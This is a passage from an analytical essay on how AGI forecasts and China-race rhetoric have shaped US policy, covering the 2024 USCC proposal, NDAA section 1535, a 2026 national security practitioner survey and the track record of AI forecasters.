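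Some retellings then made the proposal sound more official than it was. The Decoder headlined its article *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, although the text attributed the proposal to a commission.

### Whether the essay influenced the commission

The commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in early 2025 that when he put the idea to his colleagues, he said "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is. He did not want to wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. He said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that the United States had to be the first mover.

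Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner in that interview, and neither the recommendation nor the Reuters story names him. No public account from the commission shows that the essay influenced it.

There are reasons to suspect that the essay influenced the commission's recommendation. It was widely read, it appeared four months before the commissioners finished their research in October, and both texts present AGI as a national contest that the government should join. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. But Americans have compared ambitious technology programmes to the Manhattan Project for decades, and Kuiken, a former Senate aide, could have made the comparison without the essay. Aschenbrenner also thought it urgent that the labs protect their secrets first, while the two actions under the commission's recommendation concern money and supplies. Settling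 the question would require applying Haas's method to drafts, emails and interviews from before and after June 2024.

The texts show the claim about China becoming more certain. Aschenbrenner wrote that China would probably race and that Americans should plan for it. Kuiken presented a Chinese race as a prudent assumption. Helberg stated it as a fact, and his was the version that reached newspaper readers. This could have happened without anyone lying or even reading the others.

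### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The commission's 2025 report had a different top recommendation, a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions. According to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the second recommendation concerned the race with China in advanced technologies, including AI, and was in a classified annex. The public therefore cannot tell whether the commissioners repeated their AGI proposal. They did apply the claim about decisive power to quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quoted their view that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption that protects the digital economy.

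By November 2026 Kuiken was the commission's vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations that year, mainly on AI, chips and data security. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about China's bid to control the AI "stack", the chain of products from chips to finished models, a goal that doesn't require trying to build AGI.

The language of racing spread further than the proposal did. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that legislators from both parties supported keeping America's lead at a hearing on 11 June 2026. Two weeks later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worried publicly that China was eroding that lead. The article about them, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026), took its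 headline from a comparison of the two countries to a superhero and a supervillain.

That autumn politicians also used China as a reason to avoid regulation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (AFP, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). The commission had used the race in 2024 to ask for an emergency programme, whereas Johnson used it to ask the government to do less. Both treated the threat from China as a reason to set aside measures that officials might otherwise have wanted.

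Some cooperation continued. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a system under which it and China would warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal resembles the 1963 hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to while both continued to build missiles.

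### What is known of Beijing's aims

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee on competition with China on 16 April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (Chan 2026). He said they wanted AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services. He cited the 2017 plan and the "AI Plus" programme, which the Chinese cabinet launched in August 2025 with targets for adoption. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building AGI, though.

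The same difference between a state and its companies existed in the United States when the commission reported. OpenAI was trying to build AGI, and the commission was asking Congress to adopt the goal. Companies in both countries were pursuing AGI in 2024, but neither government was known to have a project to build it, so whether the countries were racing depends on whether company ambitions are enough for a race.

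Chinese documents are easy to misread in translation. Luong (2026), a staff member at the commission, explains in *Two Loops* that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 puts "general" before "artificial". Translators often render it as "artificial general intelligence", but in Chinese documents it means AI with broad abilities and does not set human intelligence as the standard. Luong defines it by goals such as raising manufacturing productivity. An American who searches translated policy papers for "AGI" could find many examples and mistake them for evidence of a race. Luong contrasts the Chinese idea with the commission's 2024 definition of AGI, so the commission has itself published a good reason to doubt Helberg's statement.

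Spending also suggests different priorities. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put China's total at $98 billion. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. A secret state programme on the American scale would need chips that Chinese companies have trouble buying or making.

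But low spending is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want, because American export controls limit what China can buy. Luong calls it an open question whether China prefers its strategy or has adapted to necessity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise describes a Chinese focus on putting AI to use that takes account of the country's constraints. If the strategy comes from necessity, it could change once Huawei and others make enough good chips.

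The newest American investigation supports Chan's view. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners in a joint inquiry concluded that China releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a strategy to make other countries dependent on it. They compared this with the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American phone networks. None of their five headline findings is about AGI. The politicians involved would have had good reason to publicise a Chinese AGI project, so this omission is better evidence than the same finding from a critic of the race.

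Beijing's public statements are little help in judging whether China plans to race. In September the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering" after he had urged Washington to impede China, according to Linford (2026), *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*, a newsletter relaying a Guardian report. China's spy chief warned at the same time that AI threatened Communist Party rule. A government would reject an American proposal to hold it back whether it planned to race or only wanted to sell cheap models. The spy chief's warning suggests a motive for controlling AI tightly, one of the possibilities Aschenbrenner allowed for but told readers not to count on.

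### The case for racing

The advocates' best evidence is what Chinese companies can already do. Early in 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a combined index of tests, at about a quarter of the price, according to Luong. Chan put the Chinese lag at several months or more, despite the export controls. A lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. If Chinese models follow the same curve as the public models that METR tests, seven months behind, then when time horizons doubled every seven months, American models could handle tasks twice as long as Chinese models could. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, they could handle tasks nearly four times as long. If AI research becomes automated, the gap could widen much faster, which is why Aschenbrenner thought even months could be decisive.

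The argument from surprise is also stronger than Lovely's criticism suggests. Governments often have to prepare for things they have no proof of, and American analysts have erred in both directions. They claimed a missile gap that did not exist, then later spent years denying that Moscow would try to match American missiles. Two months after the commission's report, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many Americans by coming close to the best American systems. In September 2026 the House intelligence committee warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

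Still, the surprise from DeepSeek was how efficiently a private company could work, and it did not reveal a government plan. Someone who plans for surprise also needs to say what evidence would change the plan. If signs of a Chinese AGI project would justify a race, and so would their absence because China might be hiding the project, no intelligence report could count against racing. Team B reasoned about Soviet submarine detection in much the same way.

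The harm from coming second is the hardest part of the case to dismiss, because nobody can show that it would be small. Many people who dislike the race would still rather not live under an authoritarian government with a monopoly on superintelligence. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer compares two possible owners of a controllable system and does not address a system that neither could control.

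Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead over China so that it could use the extra time for safety. But this requires the leading American companies to slow down together. In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither could use a two-year lead over China to pause if the other was two months behind.

### A race that creates itself

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making cooperation harder and by starting a real race. A real race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI development as a shared project.

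An invented example shows when this possibility should change a government's decision. US officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China will make an all-out attempt at AGI if the United States does nothing special. They count coming second as a loss of 100 and a crash programme as a loss of 10. Without the programme, they would certainly lose to an all-out Chinese attempt, so their expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20. With it, they would lose to such an attempt 30 percent of the time, so their expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 6, plus 10 for the programme, for a total of 16. Racing has the lower expected loss, so they should race even though China probably is not racing.

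But if the programme alarms Beijing and raises the chance of a Chinese attempt to 60 percent, the expected loss becomes 18 plus 10, or 28, and they should not race. With these numbers, the programme is a mistake if it pushes the chance of a Chinese attempt above one in three. Kuiken's argument is sound for the first calculation but leaves out the programme's effect on Beijing.

The best evidence of how Beijing reacts comes from American restrictions on chips. Chan testified that the restrictions on Huawei, followed by the wider export controls of 2022 and 2023, shocked the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. He called the resulting effort "Manhattan Project-like". Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. The controls slowed Chinese AI for a time, but they also helped create the independent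 competitor that some Americans had feared. An American AGI programme would not deprive China of anything as directly, so Beijing might react less strongly. It might also react more strongly, if its leaders believed American officials who said that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the world.

Aschenbrenner expected rapid progress to alert Chinese leaders whatever Washington did, as companies earned more and built larger data centres. If he is right, an official American programme adds little to the chance that China will try to build AGI. More than two years after his essay, American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to Chan, but public evidence still did not show that Beijing had adopted AGI as its goal.

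The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment Lovely reprinted, explained why China might not race to build AGI. He cited the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. After meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024, Hsu reported that people there had no interest in racing and were confident that China could copy any breakthrough within a few years, then make the product more cheaply. Hsu's impressions are second-hand and two years old, but they are consistent with the House investigation, which concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Chan thinks this copying explains only part of that progress. To the extent that China follows by copying, a faster American programme also brings forward Chinese AGI, unless the labs first learn to protect what they build.

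Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it won the race by a year. He argued that once AGI existed, other countries would know it was possible and start their own programmes. America could use its year to sabotage them, offer them a deal or enjoy the economic growth, and he doubted that advocates of the race had chosen among these options. He added that the builders of the first atomic bomb should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany had no serious rival project. Aschenbrenner's answer is an American-led system for preventing the spread of dangerous AI, but the commission's recommendation covers only acquiring AGI.

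AI companies may benefit from talk of a race with China whether or not the race is real. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that stories of an "AGI arms race" make developers look like strategic assets, which helps them justify huge investments and influence the rules they have to follow. The paper uses "deep hype" to mean promises about a future so vague and distant that nobody can check them now. OpenAI had asked for more government funding a week before the commission reported, and the company's chief lobbyist had warned of a "compute gap" with China.

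This paper is theoretical, draws on public statements and does not test whether China is racing. Its account fits some claims better than others. A forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 is easy to check in 2028. The commission's recommendation gave no date, defined AGI inconsistently and included an unproven claim about a rival's intentions, so it would be much harder to prove wrong.

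## What officials have taken up, and whether forecasts were the cause

Officials can take up a claim about AGI without acting on it. They may only notice it, or they may believe it, write it into a document or a law, or spend money on it. Each level commits them further than the last, and showing that they reached it takes a different kind of evidence.

| Level | What officials do | What would show it |
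|---|---|---|
| Notice | Mention the claim, or listen to someone who makes it | Interviews, hearing records, calendars |
| Belief | Treat the claim as probably true | A stated estimate, or plans that make sense only if the claim is true |
| Documents and law | Write the claim into a strategy, report or statute | The text, and drafts that show when the claim entered it |
| Money | Pay for something because of the claim | Budgets with a stated purpose |

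Officials do not always reach these levels in order. Members of Congress vote for defence bills with clauses they have never read, and a general who doubts that AGI will ever arrive may still buy a lot of AI.

In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who have advised the US government on defence since 1960, reported to the Pentagon on AI and AGI. They described AGI as a small research field that drew attention out of proportion to its size and results. This was fair at the time, when the most famous AI program could only play Go. Less than nine years later, Congress ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI.

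### What officials have said

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had recently been President Biden's special adviser on AI, told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that he disliked the term AGI but expected systems that fitted it within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He had already left the White House when he said this. Before joining the government he had worked at CSET, one of the think tanks that bring AI forecasts to officials, so his case is weak evidence that forecasters can persuade an outsider.

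Vice President J. D. Vance was much further from that network. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read *AI 2027*. Few public statements link a senior official so directly to a particular forecast. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He was thinking about the scenario in terms of a race with China, but he did not adopt its date.

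By 2026 the US intelligence agencies had put AI near the centre of their annual threat report and called it a "defining technology" of the century, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). This shows that they took AI seriously, but it is also consistent with expecting AGI in 2060 or never.

Interest has also grown in Congress. In the July 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an advocate who runs a think tank counted 40 current members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control of AI, about 7 percent of Congress. The essay says this number has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023, when only a handful had done so. That rate doesn't match the counts, because growth from five members to 40 would be three doublings in about 40 months, or more than a year for each. The faster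 rate could describe only a recent part of the rise. The advocate thought that roughly three members would push for safety even if doing so put them at some disadvantage.

### The 2026 survey of national security practitioners

Public statements come from people who choose to speak, so a confidential survey is a better way to find out what officials believe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such survey of American national security practitioners on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors on the National Security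 Council staff.

The researchers defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all of them.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median best guess 2032; 63% said by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will AGI lead to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical, 5% very confident |
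| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more |

The disagreement over whether there will be clear warning signs matters because a government that expects them can wait for them. Respondents who expected signs still worried about what would follow, since respondents widely agreed that no procedure exists for turning a warning into a decision. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

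Most of these respondents cannot have equated loss of control with disaster. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control was one in three, yet most put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10 percent. Some may have been thinking of people gradually handing decisions to machines, which 39 percent ranked among the top three threats from AI, while 72 percent named deliberate misuse by an adversary.

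A minority of respondents rejected AGI as a basis for policy. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the armed forces can improve their capabilities without judging how likely AGI is, and several suspected companies of defining the term to attract investment. The researchers call this group "a vocal minority" but give no count, because the objections came from optional written comments. The objectors may not all expect AGI late, since a respondent could have guessed 2032 and still thought the date useless for planning.

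Some survey respondents also had trouble with percentiles, the forecasters' usual language. The researchers asked each person for a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. Nineteen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent date later than their 50 percent date. The researchers reversed two sets that were exactly backwards and kept only the medians from the other 17. Some people may have misread the form, but a briefer who quotes percentiles to six officials should probably expect one to misunderstand.

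*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the survey's launch event. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey, said at the event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate was 33 percent. She also said that over half put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That was true of 61 percent of the 56 people who gave a usable answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

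### AGI in defence law

Congress wrote AGI into law in December 2025, in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The section ordered the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its chairs. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws. The committee must:

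- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against it;
- report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public.

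Congress has therefore told the Pentagon to study AGI timelines, without endorsing anyone's date.

U.S. Senate's *S2604* (2025), a bill from 31 July 2025, would have created an earlier version of the committee, called the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". CongressDocket's *S 2604*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, lists the same chairs, almost the same members and the same April deadline as the December version. By December, the committee's name no longer mentioned AGI, but its duties still did. The new name may have been easier to defend to colleagues who thought AGI was science fiction, or it may have described a broader job.

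Congress also left AGI undefined, as Lawfare pointed out. Lawfare's contributors described AGI as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought, while DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition, AI that can match or exceed people at any task. The committee can choose either definition or another, and its choice could move its forecast by years.

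The list of technologies in section 1535 gives a clue to where the idea came from. It includes frontier models and AI agents, but also neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, and applications of cognitive science. People who think AGI will need new ideas tend to stress these approaches. The AI Futures Project expects AGI mainly because AI will speed up AI research, and the list does not mention automated research. *AI 2027* came out almost four months before the Senate bill, so the drafters could have drawn on it. Whoever wrote the list either had not taken up its account or did not think it belonged there.

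The deadlines do not suggest much urgency either. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), another section gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. The steering committee expires on 31 December 2027. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 dates are right, automated AI researchers will probably arrive before the committee expires and before the major models have to be assessed. Legislators who expected that would probably not have allowed so much time. However, the forecasters expected it later when the law passed, and defence bills often set deadlines of a year or more by convention.

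The committee has no staff or budget, and it could meet as few as three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues warned that its members might hand the work to subordinates, who would write something that satisfied Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. At the end of June 2026 they could find no public sign that the committee existed, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary in March asking for a briefing on the plans, with an emphasis on competition with China. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the department, so at least some legislators wanted to go further.

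### What Congress and the Pentagon pay for

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, dated 31 August 2026, includes a comparison between AI and the 9/11 attacks that came from Buchanan, who had testified to the committee. He recalled the 9/11 Commission's finding of a "failure of imagination" and said that AI posed a similar challenge, because the technology was moving faster than institutions and private companies held the most important data.

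Members took up his sense of urgency but gave no timeline. Their recommendation on "Black Swan" risks (rare, severe surprises) concerns terrorists who might use AI to build biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and it does not mention AGI. The danger they describe comes from better versions of today's models. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) estimated that about a tenth of the report concerned AI and criticized it for offering few specific measures. The members did ask the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, and in July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) had already approved a bill that would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence and cyber missions.

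The Pentagon has similar priorities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its January 2026 AI strategy, which holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum that June gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying rules so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Neither policy funds building AGI, as the 2024 commission had wanted. An official can support both because of what current models can do, without any view on when AGI will arrive.

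### Why the practitioners' dates resemble the forecasters'

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that their respondents' dates "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions". They cite the AI Futures Project's model and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is an easier milestone than the one in the survey. But the survey's date of 2032 is also close to more comparable forecasts. Metaculus users' median for AGI was about 2033 early in the year, and in January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland gave dates for AGI on either side of 2032.

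Forecasters may have persuaded the respondents, who have certainly picked up some of the vocabulary. One complained that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", a catchphrase that began inside OpenAI. Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist, said at the launch that national security people agreed more about AI's part in biological weapons risk than the people she talks to who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is only her impression, but it fits MacKenzie's finding that people who use a technical claim often doubt it less than those who produce it. The users have to get their confidence from somebody, possibly forecasters.

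The match could also come from how the institute found its respondents, without anyone having been persuaded. It recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who take AI seriously could lead it to more people who do. Ninety-three percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which had paid for the 2025 meeting on AGI in the Capitol, supported the survey, and two of its four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. These ties don't show that anyone slanted the questions, but they make the survey part of the network whose influence it might otherwise help to measure.

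The share expecting AGI by 2035 could be much lower among everyone invited to the survey than among those who completed it. If 80 percent of the 111 respondents expected AGI by then, that is about 89 people. If half of the 239 people who did not complete the survey agree with them, the share among everyone invited would be about 60 percent. If one in five agrees, it would be about 39 percent. The 350 people invited were also not a random sample of officials, and awareness may be much lower outside such circles. The advocate who counted members of Congress estimates that at least a third of the policymakers met at international forums did not know that serious people think AI is a big problem.

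The remaining explanation is that officials and forecasters were responding to the same events. The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 while responses were still coming in. Officials could be impressed by a program that breaks into computers without hearing from forecasters. Most respondents used AI tools several times a week, and several wrote that they had shortened their own forecasts in recent months as new abilities arrived faster than they had expected. The Hugging Face attack cannot have influenced the answers, because OpenAI disclosed it six days after the survey closed.

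Anthropic's June release offers a rough test of whether new abilities drive beliefs. If they do, people who answered after 9 June should have given earlier dates for AGI than people who answered before. The test is imperfect because people who answer promptly may differ from those who need reminding, but it requires only data the institute already has.

Selection probably explains much of why the survey's median was as early as 2032, and visible progress explains why informed people have been moving their dates forward. Persuasion is harder to separate from progress, because many officials learn about progress from charts made by forecasters and evaluators. November 2026 offers a better chance to separate the two. The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, and outsiders could not see much of the report's evidence. If a repeat of the survey found that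 practitioners had moved their dates by a similar amount, persuasion would be the more likely cause, unless a striking new model had impressed everyone in the meantime.

### What documents and meetings could show

Haas's method compares what officials thought before and after experts reached them, which requires records. Section 1535 would be a good place to use it, because congressional staff know who proposed the committee and who changed its name, and successive drafts would show whether the list of technologies came from an outside group's memo. The best clue is distinctive wording. Thousands of people have written that AGI may arrive by 2030, but a draft that used the AI Futures Project's term "Superhuman AI Researcher" would almost certainly have drawn on its work.

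Lobbyists' accounts are weaker evidence. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists section 1535 among its successes. It also says it helped keep the section on assessing AI models in the bill during negotiations between the House and Senate. A group that depends on donors has reason to overstate its influence, so a historian would want a congressional staff member to confirm these claims.

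Meeting records can show that an official had the chance to hear a forecast, but not whether it influenced them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Industry's meetings did not stop the European Union from adopting its AI Act the following year, though they may have changed what went into it. Members of the US Congress do not have to publish their meetings, and the freedom of information law covers the Pentagon but not Congress.

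Sometimes an argument can be traced from its source to the officials who used it. Buchanan made his comparison in testimony, the House Intelligence Committee quoted him by name, and Gizmodo also credited him. But members might have made the same recommendations without his argument, since intelligence committees were already worried about terrorists and weapons.

When the steering committee's report comes out, readers will be able to check which forecasts it cites, how it defines AGI, and whether it gives a range of dates or a single year. But officials may cite a forecast to support a decision they had already made. Stronger evidence that forecasts influenced policy would be a draft that changed after a briefing, or a recommendation that makes sense only if AGI is a few years away.

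### Anton Leicht and the policy window

In May 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Powerless Predictions* that forecasts had done remarkably little for AI policy, even in the organisations closest to the forecasters. He thought too little political strategy connected prediction to advocacy. Many people forecast AI progress and many lobby on AI, he argued, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for the lobbying.

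Leicht gave examples from 2023 and 2024. Advocates tied rules to the amount of computation used in training even though that measure was becoming less precise, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. They did not foresee that profitable uses of AI would change governments' incentives, or that close ties to one party would make their gains easy to reverse, as when Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI. Some exaggerated the harm that current models could do and lost credibility when it did not occur. Leicht thought their own forecasts could have warned them.

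Leicht's remedy rests on policy windows, short periods when officials are open to new proposals. The political scientist John Kingdon made the idea well known in the 1980s. Leicht thought windows mattered more in AI than elsewhere because the technology can make a proposal obsolete before its supporters finish drafting it. He also thought they mattered more because politicians have few settled positions on AI, so a shock can change their minds. Outside the windows, commercial and geopolitical pressure usually outweighs new proposals. He therefore wanted each organisation to bet on one version of the future. A group that expected AI to destroy jobs first would build alliances with unions and write labour policy, accepting that it might become irrelevant if a cyberattack came first.

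Events since then mostly support his view of policy windows. Legislators proposed security audits and a kill switch for AI soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and bills on liability followed in September. Earlier forecasts had led to nothing comparable. The attack also helped people who had in effect made the bet he recommended. Cotra, Kokotajlo and METR's staff had spent years working on the danger of losing control of AI, so they were credible when senators needed witnesses. But they were more successful at getting invited to testify than at winning support for distinctive proposals such as Kokotajlo's limit on computing power.

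Section 1535 is a partial exception, because it became law without any such shock. Congress put it in the defence authorisation act, which it passes every year and which Basumallik and colleagues describe as one of the few "must-pass" bills. Kingdon knew that some policy windows open on a schedule, but Leicht barely discusses these. Even so, Congress gave the committee no money or staff, about what Leicht would expect for a proposal with no crisis behind it.

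His explanation for the earlier defeats is less certain. An organisation can read the forecasts, plan well and still lose to better-funded opponents, so a lost bill does not show that its supporters ignored the forecasts. The advocate who counted members of Congress instead blames a shortage of conversations with officials. The advocate says that the AI safety field in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that officials need to hear a message several times from independent people before they act on it. Both explanations could be right if early conversations decide whom officials call when they have an opportunity to act. But conversations alone seem to work slowly, since the advocate counted roughly three committed members of Congress after more than three years.

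Forecasters have begun to propose policy themselves. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the world avoids disaster through an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Unlike *AI 2027*, it sets out a political goal with a deadline. The plan depends on both governments, and neither has shown any sign of planning around the forecasters' dates.

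## How forecasters gain and lose credibility

An official who reads that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 cannot test the claim before then and seldom has time to examine the model behind it, so the official has to judge the forecasters instead. Credibility here means an audience's willingness to rely on a claim it cannot check. Forecasters can gain or lose it for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right.

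In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the expert committees that advise American regulators on matters such as pesticides and air pollution. The agencies often had to decide before the evidence was complete, so the committees reviewed the science and also judged how much evidence was enough, which is partly a question of policy. Calling the whole judgement "science" helped protect it from people who disliked the result. Jasanoff thought the best these advisers could offer was "serviceable truth", sound enough to satisfy scientists and definite enough to support a decision.

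AGI forecasters often invite doubt about their dates by recommending a policy at the same time. When Lifland and colleagues moved their dates into 2027, they also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which gives opponents of a pause a reason to doubt the forecast.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the arguments scientists use to separate their own work from its rivals. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical when comparing it with religion and as theoretical when comparing it with engineering. People argued over *AI 2027* in a similar way. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the psychologist Gary Marcus repeated his earlier verdict that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues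 had presented themselves as proven forecasters, with biographies saying that Kokotajlo's past predictions "have held up well" and that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

### Track record

Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander opened his introduction to *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten with the essay and wrote "He got it all right", then immediately admitted that this was not literally true. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". They also discussed its misses.

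| What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue would cover training costs of over $100 million | It did |
| The United States and China would fight over chip exports in 2024 | Washington restricted exports in late 2022 |
| By 2025, making models work longer on an answer would matter more than making them bigger | Broadly right |
| The chip shortage would ease in 2024 | It got worse |
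| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship would have split the internet into separate political camps | They had not |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. An official should also ask how many other people made forecasts. If a hundred people had written such essays in 2021, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing this well by luck, about five would seem prescient today, and readers would hear only about them. The essay made so many separate claims that luck is unlikely to explain all of its success, but its forecast stopped in 2026, before reaching AGI.

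A good forecasting record can also mislead when it wasn't selected in hindsight. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay. By 2023 they had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90 percent ranges. Anyone checking in 2022 would have had good reason to trust the next survey. Yet the researchers who answered the same questions that summer were too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached, with eight falling outside their 90 percent ranges. They expected an AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had beaten champions in 2019.

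Alexander's explanation is that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. Someone who always answers "six years" will look accurate if asked in 2016 about an event that comes in 2022, but badly wrong if asked again in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved back three years. Most of these researchers were specialists who may never have thought about such questions, so this applies less to full-time forecasters.

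The AI Futures Project has also scored its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction with events and estimated that progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Scores on a leading coding test had reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, where they had predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

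The scenario, published in April 2025, put the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, those intervals would stretch to about 32 and 51 months, so the leap would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

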